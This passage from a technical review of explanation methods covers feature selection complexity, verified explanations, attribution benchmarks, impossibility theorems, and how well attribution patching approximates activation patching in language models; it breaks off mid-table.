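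For example, suppose a function checks whether a string of eight digits contains three zeros in a row. For the string 01000010, fixing three neighbouring zeros guarantees a positive answer whatever the other five digits are. The string has four zeros in a row, so we can fix either the first three or the last three of them. The smallest selection that guarantees the answer therefore isn't always unique.

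Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether some selection of at most k features keeps the prediction with a required probability is NP^PP-complete when that probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The NP part comes from choosing among the possible selections. The PP part comes from deciding whether a given selection's probability reaches the threshold, which is hard if the two may be arbitrarily close. If there is a clear gap between the probabilities of good and bad selections, sampling solves the second part and the complexity falls to NP^BPP.

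Even with such a gap, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a selection within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Selecting all d features is already within a factor of d, so an efficient algorithm can't guarantee a much better approximation than that.

The result also holds for ReLU networks, because networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1 can simulate the logical circuits in the proof. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that the problem is as hard for ordinary trained networks. But it does mean that greedy methods can't be guaranteed to find small selections for every network.

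If a selection must keep the output the same for every value of the other features, it can be too large to be informative, and finding a small one is also hard in general. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a small patch designed to fool a classifier can often change its prediction. A selection that rules this out has to cover most of the picture, however small the object is.

### Formally verified explanations

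One way to keep verified selections smaller is to limit how much the unselected features may change. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which finds selections for which the prediction stays the same under any combination of changes to the unselected pixels, as long as each pixel changes by at most ε. The method needs no off value because it doesn't switch any features off.

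VeriX+ first ranks the pixels by how far the score of the predicted class could fall if only that pixel changed. It then goes through them from the least to the most influential. At each step, a verification program tries to prove that the prediction can't change if the pixel varies along with those already allowed to vary. If the proof succeeds, VeriX+ allows the pixel to vary in later steps. Otherwise, it adds the pixel to the selection. Testing pixels in batches saves time, because one proof can cover a whole batch.

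The result is "minimal", meaning that we can't release any one selected pixel without losing the guarantee. It isn't necessarily the "minimum", the smallest possible selection, which Wu and colleagues consider generally too expensive to find. They report these averages for the first 100 test images, excluding images where the prediction was already safe with every pixel free to change:

| Images | Network | Largest change allowed | Pixels selected | Seconds per explanation |
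|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 5% | 179.5 | 28.4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 5% | 100.8 | 42.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Fully connected | 1% | 333.6 | 149.7 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Convolutional | 1% | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 1% | 465.8 | 238.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 1% | 553.5 | 371.1 |

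For the last network, guaranteeing the prediction meant fixing more than half of the 1,024 pixels in each picture, even though the others could change by only 1%, or less than three levels on a 256-level scale. The guarantee doesn't cover turning the other pixels black.

More robust networks needed smaller selections. For correctly classified digits, adversarial training reduced the average selection from 177 pixels to 128. It also raised the share of images that needed no selection from 4% to 52.3%. Wrong predictions needed much larger selections than correct ones (399 pixels for the ordinary network), so a large selection can be a warning that the prediction is wrong.

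EVA, a 2023 method from Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don’t Lie to Me!*, uses verification to score features instead of selecting them. It computes an upper bound A on how far another class's score could exceed the predicted class's score when the input changes by at most ε. If A is zero or less, no allowed change can alter the prediction. The score of a group of features u is how much the bound falls when we hold that group fixed:

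score(u) = A(all features free) − A(u fixed)

In the three-feature model, the output of 0.5 is 0.1 above the decision threshold. If each feature can change by 0.05, the output can fall by 0.05 × (3 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.195, which is more than the 0.1 needed to change the decision. Holding x₁ fixed reduces the possible fall by 0.15, to 0.045, so x₁ gets a score of 0.15. The scores of x₂ and x₃ are 0.005 and 0.04. Each score is 0.05 times the size of the feature's slope, so in a linear model EVA ranks the features in the same order as the absolute gradient.

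In a deep network, the bounds usually overestimate what the allowed changes can do. On MNIST, the average bound with all features free was 4.58 with the loosest verification method that Fel and colleagues tried and 1.55 with the tightest, so at least 3.03 of the first figure was overestimation. Even the tightest average is above zero, so it doesn't guarantee the prediction for a typical image. To guarantee it for a selection, we would have to hold the selected features fixed and check that the bound is zero or less.

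Full verification wasn't practical for the large ImageNet network, so Fel and colleagues sampled changes to the image to estimate the range of activity in the second-to-last layer, then verified only the rest of the network. Sampling can miss the extreme values, so this version doesn't provide the guarantee.

The guarantees differ in both the model and the changes they cover:

| Guarantee | Model | Changes covered | Off value | Result |
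|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative smoothing | Smoothed and retrained in the experiments | Up to r unselected features added to the selection or removed from the full input | Zero | Prediction survives every such change |
| Soft stability | Original | Up to r features added to the selection | Zero in the experiments | Estimated share that keep the prediction, with a stated error and confidence |
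| Sample without failures | Original | Up to r features added to the selection | Zero in the experiments | Upper limit on the share of failures, with a stated confidence |
| Probabilistic selection in Wäldchen and colleagues | Original, with inputs of 0 or 1 | All unselected features take random values | Random | Output survives with at least the chosen probability |
| VeriX+ | Original | Unselected features change by at most ε | None | Prediction survives every such change |
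| EVA, fully verified version | Original | Features not held fixed change by at most ε | None | Prediction survives if the bound is zero or less |

Even for a linear model, selected features can form a verified explanation without keeping the decision when the others are switched off, and vice versa. In the three-feature example with changes of up to 0.05, x₁ alone is a verified explanation because changes to x₂ and x₃ can lower the output by only 0.045. But switching both of them off changes the decision to "no". Selecting x₂ alone keeps the decision when x₁ and x₃ are off, but it isn't a verified explanation, because small changes to those two features can lower the output by 0.19. Selecting both x₁ and x₂ passes both tests.

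## Which explanation better predicts how the output changes?

Gradients generally predict the effects of small changes better, while on/off explanations predict the effects of removing features better. This is largely because of how the methods compute their scores, so a test that removes features favours methods based on removal. No method predicts every kind of change well, and SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for small changes to the input.

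### Eight methods as linear fits

Han and colleagues treat an explanation as a simple function g that imitates the network f around the input x. To find it, we need a class of simple functions G, a neighbourhood of changed inputs, and a loss ℓ that measures the gap between f and g at each changed input. The explanation is the function with the lowest average loss:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

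Here ξ is a random change to x. Han and colleagues call this "local function approximation" and prove that eight common methods are versions of it. In all eight, g is linear and its weights are the scores. The off value is zero:

| Method | Changed inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise whose width shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
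| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| Integrated gradients | x times one random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | x times one random number just below 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x under random masks, with more weight on masks close to the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x under random masks, with more weight on masks with few features on or few off | Squared error |
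| Occlusion | x with one feature off | Squared error for the drop in output |

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while the gradient-matching loss, ‖∇f − ∇g‖², compares their gradients. The gradient of a linear function is its weight vector w, so for SmoothGrad we minimise E[‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖²]. The solution is the average gradient, w = E[∇f(x + ξ)], which is SmoothGrad's formula. For integrated gradients, the noise multiplies the input, so the chain rule adds a factor of xᵢ to each score.

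This helps explain why two methods can disagree about the same prediction, since each may be accurate for its own neighbourhood. But the framework doesn't cover every popular method. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, so its scores can't be an approximation of that function alone.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that every simple explanation of a more complex network predicts badly somewhere. They measure the distance between f and the class G by finding the simple function with the smallest worst-case loss:

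d(f, G) = min over g in G of the largest loss ℓ(f, g) at any input

According to the theorem, an explanation g* that fits well in its own neighbourhood always has a largest loss of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood.

This follows almost immediately from the definition. Every function in G, including g*, has a worst-case loss of at least d(f, G). We can therefore take the input where g* has the largest loss and use the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood.

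For example, take f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, with the input at 0.5 and the absolute error as the loss:

| Linear function | Error at 0 | Error at 0.51 | Error at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the gradient: x − 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| From switching x to zero: 0.5x | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.5 |
| Smallest worst-case error: x − 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1249 | 0.125 |

The gradient predicts the output best for a change of 0.01, and switching predicts it exactly when the feature is off. The smallest worst-case error any straight line can achieve is 0.125, which is the value of d(f, G).

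The theorem also applies if we only care about masks. In the earlier redundancy example, where either feature is enough, the equally weighted fit is off by 0.25 at all four masks. No other linear function of the mask has a smaller worst-case error.

However, we can't tell from the theorem whether the badly predicted inputs matter. An error at a distant input is harmless if we only want to predict the effects of small changes to the input. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the "best" explanation is futile until we specify a neighbourhood.

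### Model recovery

Han and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement called "model recovery". If the network belongs to the simple class G, the method should return that network for at least one neighbourhood of the type it uses.

For the earlier linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ at the input (0.1, 10), the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all return the weights, (3, 0.1), while the other five methods return the weights times the inputs, (0.3, 1.0). Han and colleagues found the same split in a linear regression trained on real data. They therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous inputs, and on/off methods for inputs that can only be 0 or 1. For features with several separate values, such as a number of children, they recommend none of the eight, because no method in the table samples changes of that kind.

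One reply is that weights times inputs measure the total change in output, while the weights alone measure sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that these two kinds of score should be compared separately. The scores (0.3, 1.0) predict every masked output of this model exactly. We can also recover the weights by dividing each score by the feature's value, unless that value is zero, in which case the score is zero whatever the weight. Han and colleagues suggest a modified loss that removes the multiplication by the input. For linear models, then, the scores fail their requirement mostly because they are in units of output rather than output per unit of input.

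The case against on/off methods is stronger for functions that curve between the on and off states. Suppose f(x) = sin(wx) and the input is x = 1. If w is π, 2π or 3π, the output is 0 whether the feature is on (x = 1) or off (x = 0), so masks can't distinguish these functions from each other or from a function that is always zero. Gaussian noise also produces inputs between 0 and 1, where the functions differ.

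Han and colleagues state this result for every w at or above a multiple of π divided by the input, but their argument holds only when w equals such a multiple. With w = 1.5π, for example, switching the feature on changes the output from 0 to −1. Even then, masks can't identify w, because w = 3.5π gives the same two outputs.

### The life-expectancy and credit experiments

Han and colleagues tested how much the type of change matters in practice, using two datasets. One has 2,938 rows of World Health Organization (WHO) data on countries, with 20 continuous features for predicting life expectancy. The other, HELOC, has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant will keep up with payments. They trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks on each dataset.

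They then explained the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test rows, using the methods in the table other than C-LIME. For each explanation, they changed the k features with the highest or lowest scores and recorded how much the prediction moved. Good scores should produce large movements for the top features and small ones for the bottom features. They ran the test once with the features set to zero and once with Gaussian noise added to them:

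| Change to the features | Methods that did best |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient × input |
| Gaussian noise added | Gradient, SmoothGrad |

The pattern held across both datasets, the models, and the tests of top and bottom features. Integrated gradients and gradient × input are in the first group even though they use gradients. The scores of all five methods include the feature's distance from zero, so the units of the scores seem to matter more here than whether a method uses masks.

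The networks may also have been close to linear. On the WHO data, the three-layer network's test error was only 16% lower than linear regression's. Picard and colleagues' earlier result for linear models predicts this pattern. The experiment therefore confirms that the type of change can determine which method predicts better, but it is weak evidence about how the methods would compare on a strongly nonlinear network.

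### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

A common benchmark deletes the features that each explanation scores highest and ranks the explanations by how fast the output falls. Han and colleagues' results imply that this favours methods fitted to deletion. The benchmark may therefore rank the wrong method first for users who want to know about small adjustments.

Some tests favour a method even more directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some evaluations check whether the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass automatically because their formulas guarantee this.

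A method can also optimise the deletion score directly. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Wang and Wang that searches for the order of deletions with the largest effect on the prediction. Such an order can score very well by exploiting the network's response to strange inputs. It then shows which deletions change the output most, but is not necessarily a good explanation of the output for the intact image.

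The test must also measure the same output that the explanation describes. As Cai and colleagues show, a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. Suppose two classes both have a logit of 1 without the feature, and have logits of 2 and 3 with it. Adding the feature raises the first class's logit but lowers its probability from 50% to 27%, so a positive score would be correct only if the explanation were for the logit.

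One precaution is to repeat a test with several kinds of deletion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) does this for breast MRI scans, using black patches, white patches, patches set to the scan's minimum intensity, and a method that leaves patches out of a transformer's computation. The black and white values are far outside the range of the test scans, so an explanation that does well only with these may be predicting how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

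### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues measure predictive power directly. We choose a distribution of changes, use the scores to forecast the effect of each change, and average the squared errors. They call the result infidelity:

INFD = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Here φ is the list of scores and I lists how much we subtract from each feature. The product I·φ is the predicted drop in output, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

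We can calculate it for the redundancy example, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), at the input (1, 1). Switching off one feature has no effect, while switching off both lowers the output by 1:

| Scores | One feature off | Both features off | Equal mix of all three masks | One feature lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or occlusion: (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Shapley values: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.0025 |
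| Best fit to the mix: (1/3, 1/3) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.0011 |

Each set of scores predicts best in at least one column. For the mix, Shapley values predict a drop of 0.5 when one feature is off, which is wrong by 0.5, and a drop of 1 when both are off, which is correct. The average squared error over the three masks is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.17.

For any distribution of changes, the scores with the lowest infidelity come from a least-squares fit:

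φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[ I · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

The formula requires changes that vary enough for the matrix E[I Iᵀ] to have an inverse. Yeh and colleagues prove that familiar methods are the best choice for particular changes. If the change I alters one feature by a vanishingly small amount, φ* is the gradient. If it switches off one feature at a time, multiplying φ* by the feature values gives the occlusion scores. With KernelSHAP's distribution of masks, the same multiplication gives the Shapley values.

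In their experiments, they removed random squares from images and measured the infidelity of several explanations:

| Explanation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not tested |
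| Scores fitted to the removal of squares | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

As in their stability tests, they multiplied the gradients by the distance from the off value. The method in the last row has the lowest error by construction, because it minimises the error that the test measures. KernelSHAP's result is better evidence for on/off explanations, since its masks aren't squares. On CIFAR-10, its infidelity was about a third of the gradient's. But both KernelSHAP and the test remove pixels, so the result doesn't show that KernelSHAP would also do better for small changes in brightness.

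SmoothGrad lowered infidelity in every comparison in the table, though sometimes only slightly, so its greater stability didn't make its predictions worse here. Infidelity depends on the scale of the output, so the numbers for different datasets aren't comparable. A useful baseline is an explanation that scores every feature zero and so always predicts no change. In the redundancy example, its infidelity is 0.33 for the mix of masks, and the infidelity of Shapley values is half that.

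Yeh and colleagues also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to say which half each network used:

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
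| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Scores fitted to removing either half | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, so only the fitted scores clearly helped. They came from removing each half of the picture, which is almost exactly what the participants had to judge. The study was small, with 32 answers per explanation, but it suggests that matching the explanation to the question can matter a lot.

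More recent tests, including Butler and colleagues' experiments on interactions, also compare predicted and actual effects. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this inside the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. It computes its scores on a stand-in for the generator, where they can add up correctly and still mispredict effects in the original. The test therefore removes internal features from the original generator and compares the actual effects with the predicted ones. It covers the top 30 features for each of 86 targets.

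### The impossibility theorems

A positive score might seem to mean that raising a feature will raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many methods, this conclusion can be no more reliable than a guess. Their main theorem concerns changes within a chosen distance of the input and has four premises:

1. The method is complete, so its scores sum to the output minus the average output at the baseline.
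2. The method is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
3. Some of the baseline's values for the feature lie outside the range of changes we are asking about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour we want to distinguish within that range, continued by straight pieces outside it.

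Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal off values meet the first two premises. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the fourth, because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature slightly will raise or lower the output, and we have a rule that answers from the scores. Let p be its lowest probability of answering correctly for any model whose output rises, and q its lowest probability for any model whose output falls. The theorem gives

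p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves this with p = q = 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves it with p = 1 and q = 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee more.

The proof constructs two models with the same scores and opposite behaviour near the input. For example, let the input be 1 and the baseline 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
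| A: x | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B: 1.5x up to 0.8, then 2 − x | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 for both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. Any rule based on the score has to make the same prediction for both models, so the more often it is right about A, the more often it is wrong about B. To extend this to several features, we add up functions like these, and the linearity premise ensures that each feature keeps its own score.

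Conversely, two models can behave identically near the input and have any pair of scores, because changing a model's output at the baseline changes its score without affecting its behaviour near the input. Limiting how steep the models can be doesn't avoid the problem, since neither of the two models above has a slope steeper than 1.5.

### Which methods escape?

The gradient distinguishes models A and B, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still can't.

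However, how small the changes must be depends on the model. The functions 0 and Mx² both have a gradient of zero at x = 0, but at a distance δ they differ by Mδ², which we can make as large as we like by increasing M. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof chooses the distance for each model separately, although they word their result as if one distance worked for all differentiable models. For one distance to work for all the models considered, we also need a limit on their curvature, as in the earlier error bound.

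*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which models are plausible. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both can become informative if we know the model is simpler.

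Occlusion and LIME aren't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't formally cover them, but they fail on the same counterexample. When a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, occlusion, Shapley values and an unrestricted linear fit over masks all give a feature the same score. They therefore all give models A and B a score of 1. The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP either, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

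The theorem's third premise concerns nearby values and requires some baseline values to lie further away. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that on/off explanations accurately predict what happens when we switch a feature to a fixed off value. For models A and B, switching x to zero lowers the output by 1, exactly as the score predicts.

Interactions between features can still make such forecasts wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. When both are on, each has a Shapley value of zero, yet switching off either one raises the output from 0 to 1.

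### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case, so a method that fails for some models could still work well for most. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages over very simple models, such as f(x) = ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, for certain baselines, the sign of a complete method's score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope there at least a quarter of the time.

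For example, if the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. Always answering that the output falls would be about as accurate as using the score.

This result depends more on the baseline than its wording suggests. The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but this is not among the stated conditions. If the baseline is always 0.8, the score becomes 0.36a − 0.2 and the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

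Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and used 20 test examples to ask two questions:

- Does raising a feature increase the output more than lowering it does?
- Does the output vary unusually strongly when the feature changes?

They found the correct answers by running the network on 20 values of the feature, usually within 10% of its full range on either side of the original value. They then checked how well the scores predicted those answers.

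SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Integrated gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set each feature to its minimum than with one of all zeros, but it was often close to guessing with either. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was comparable to guessing.

This version of LIME added Gaussian noise instead of switching features off, as C-LIME does, so its successes are evidence for using small continuous changes rather than masks. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that local methods did better on tables because the networks used for tables were simpler. The failure of gradients on images fits the earlier evidence that a network's slopes can change within a tiny distance. A 10% change in one pixel is about 19 times the median single-pixel radius that *Towards Robust, Locally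 Linear Deep Networks* reports for its MNIST network, though that is a different network from the ones tested here.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. If an applicant wants to know whether a 5% higher income would change a credit decision, we can find out without feature scores by running the model once more with that income.

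More runs are necessary when the question covers a range of changes. Suppose we want to find out whether the output rises by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ above a feature's current value, or doesn't rise at all. If the model's slope is at most L, a rise of ε can't disappear immediately on either side of its peak. The output stays raised over a stretch 2ε/L wide, so a random query within the range finds it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The probability of finding it with n queries is

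1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries have a 92% chance of at least one success. Any rise that a query finds is real.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. With ten features, the probability of success per query is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. A 90% chance of at least one success then takes about 22,000 queries, close to the 20,000 that Bilodeau and colleagues give. They also prove that in the worst case, no way of choosing the queries can avoid this exponential growth.

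Their formula assumes that the whole raised stretch lies within the range. If the peak is at the edge of the range, half of the stretch can lie outside, which lowers the chance of hitting it to 20% for one feature. If the peak is at a corner of the range for ten features, the chance per run falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, so random sampling could need about 22 million runs. An evenly spaced grid with three values per feature always has a point close enough to the peak, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs are certain to find the rise. For 20 features, the same grid would need about 3.5 billion runs.

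We need far fewer runs to estimate how often an explanation's forecasts are wrong. We can draw random changes of the kind we care about, keep them separate from any used to compute the scores, and count how many forecasts miss by more than a chosen amount. As with stability rates, 150 changes are enough for a reasonable estimate. This may miss some rare failures, but it lets us compare a gradient and an on/off explanation on the same changes.

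## How well do gradients stand in for switching inside language models?

Gradients usually identify most of the components that matter inside a language model, but their estimates of how much each one matters can be far off. Researchers use them because a single backward pass gives a gradient for every component, while switching thousands of components one at a time takes thousands of runs. We can measure the errors by switching individual components and comparing the results with their gradients, and several papers from 2026 do so.

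### Activation patching and attribution patching

The next word after "Then, when Mary and John went to the school, John gave a phone to" should be "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the next word should be "John". We can use activation patching to find out which attention heads the model uses for this. We run the model on both prompts, copy one head's activation (the numbers it outputs) from the second run into the first, let the later layers recompute, and record how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls. Patching switches a component off by giving it the value it has on another prompt, so it removes only what differs between the two prompts.

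Let a be the component's activation on the first prompt and a + δ its activation on the second. M is the output we care about, such as the difference between the two names' logits, as a function of this one activation. The true effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching estimates it from the gradient at a:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ

This is the linear forecast from earlier, applied to an internal activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split its error into a curvature term and a remainder:

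Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ), with |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

H is the table of second derivatives of M at a, and L₃ limits how fast H changes along the patch. To derive this, write h(t) = M(a + tδ) for the output after a fraction t of the patch. The true effect is h(1) − h(0), the estimate is h′(0), and the error is

∫₀¹ (1 − t)·h″(t) dt

The integral equals ½δᵀHδ if the curvature h″ stays at its starting value, δᵀHδ. The curvature can change by up to L₃t‖δ‖³, and (1 − t)·t integrates to 1/6 from 0 to 1, so the integral can differ from ½δᵀHδ by up to L₃‖δ‖³/6. The formula needs a smooth function, so it suits models with smooth activation functions better than ReLU networks, whose gradients jump.

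For example, if M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 2 × 2 = 4. The curvature term accounts for the other 4, with no remainder.

Attribution patching takes much less computation than patching components one at a time. Patching each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 forward passes for every pair of prompts, plus two to record the original activations. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. The difference is larger for smaller components such as neurons, because a model has more of them (25,600 in a single layer of Qwen3-32B).

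### Good rankings from poor effect sizes

An early test found that attribution patching could recover known circuits, the parts of a model that carry out particular tasks, even when it estimated effect sizes poorly. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored a model's edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another, and kept the edges with the largest absolute scores. They call this method edge attribution patching.

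One comparison of edge attribution patching with ACDC, which tests edges by actually patching them, used three tasks where people had already worked out a circuit by hand: identifying the right name, completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing a number greater than a given one. Edge attribution patching was best at separating circuit edges from other edges on two of the tasks, and one version of ACDC did better on the third. The hand-made circuits are imperfect, so matching them is only limited evidence that a method works.

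Syed and colleagues then compared attribution scores with true patching effects on the documentation task, which uses a small model. The scores explained little of the variation in the true effects, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they conclude that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope doesn't support that conclusion. In a least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so with a slope of 0.531 the ratio is 0.531/0.52 ≈ 1.02. The estimates and the true effects were about equally spread out, and the slope is low mainly because the points scatter. Some individual estimates were still too large. For the outlying edges that Syed and colleagues examined, the output followed a curve that flattened along the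 patch, so the gradient at the start overestimated the effect.

A poor fit and a good ranking are compatible because a circuit only needs its edges to score above the rest. Suppose three circuit edges have true effects of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and three other edges have no effect:

| Edge | True effect | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Circuit | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Circuit | 0.8 | 6.0 |
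| Other | 0 | 0.2 |
| Other | 0 | 0.1 |
| Other | 0 | 0 |

The R² is only 0.17, mostly because of the score of 6.0, yet keeping the top three scores recovers the circuit exactly. Overestimating an important edge doesn't harm this kind of selection, but underestimating one can exclude it. Zhang and Wang describe a head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, which left it out of the top 20.

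The method can also fail completely for some choices of output. One popular choice is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero in the unmodified run and can't be negative, so that run is at a minimum and the gradient is zero. Every edge would score zero, even though patching many of them would change the predictions. Syed and colleagues therefore used other measures, such as the difference between two logits.

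### Saturated attention

Attention causes the most predictable underestimates. A head uses a softmax to turn scores into weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the head's output. With only two words, the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is its score minus the other word's score. At s = 8 the weight is 0.9997 and the curve is almost flat.

Suppose a patch moves s from 8 to −2. The weight falls to 0.119, so the head stops reading from that word and mostly reads from the other one. The gradient at s = 8 predicts almost nothing:

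| Estimate | Change in weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | −0.003 |
| Average of five gradients along the patch | −0.892 |
| Softmax recomputed after the patch | −0.881 (exact) |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduce a variant of attribution patching called AtP*. When it patches the inputs to a head's attention scores, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the layers after that. This corrects the error caused by the flat part of the softmax, but not any error caused by curvature in later layers.

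AtP* also deals with a different kind of underestimate. Suppose the gradient estimate of a component's effect on the output is 5 along one path and −5 along another, for a total of zero. If the second effect is really −3, the true total is 2, so a moderate error in one path has hidden the component completely. AtP* applies dropout to the backward pass, which leaves out some of the paths. When one of these two paths is left out, the estimate is 5 or −5, and the component shows up as worth checking.

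Kramár and colleagues check for components the method has missed by setting aside those with high scores and patching random subsets of the rest. If these joint patches have little effect, a large effect among the remaining components is unlikely. They can therefore put a statistical bound on the missed effects without patching every component.

Averaging gradients along the patch, as integrated gradients does, handles saturation without special treatment of the softmax. If we move one component at a time, the average converges on the true effect of patching it as we add points, but each component needs its own series of runs. A version for circuits that needs less compute moves all the components together between the two prompts, so each point takes one backward pass in total. Because the other components have changed too, the average may not converge on the effect of patching one component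 alone.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. For neurons, they compared the whole network's curvature with that of the neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the neuron's own curvature as a correction produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

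They therefore add the network-level term to the estimate:

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

We can compute the product Hδ without building the full table H by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ, and differentiating the result. If the patch is too long for a single expansion, we can divide it into K steps and apply the correction at each one. Each step has a remainder of at most L₃‖δ/K‖³/6, so the K remainders add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

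They tested models from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B on three tasks: choosing the right name, completing a fact, and naming a greater number. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
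|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
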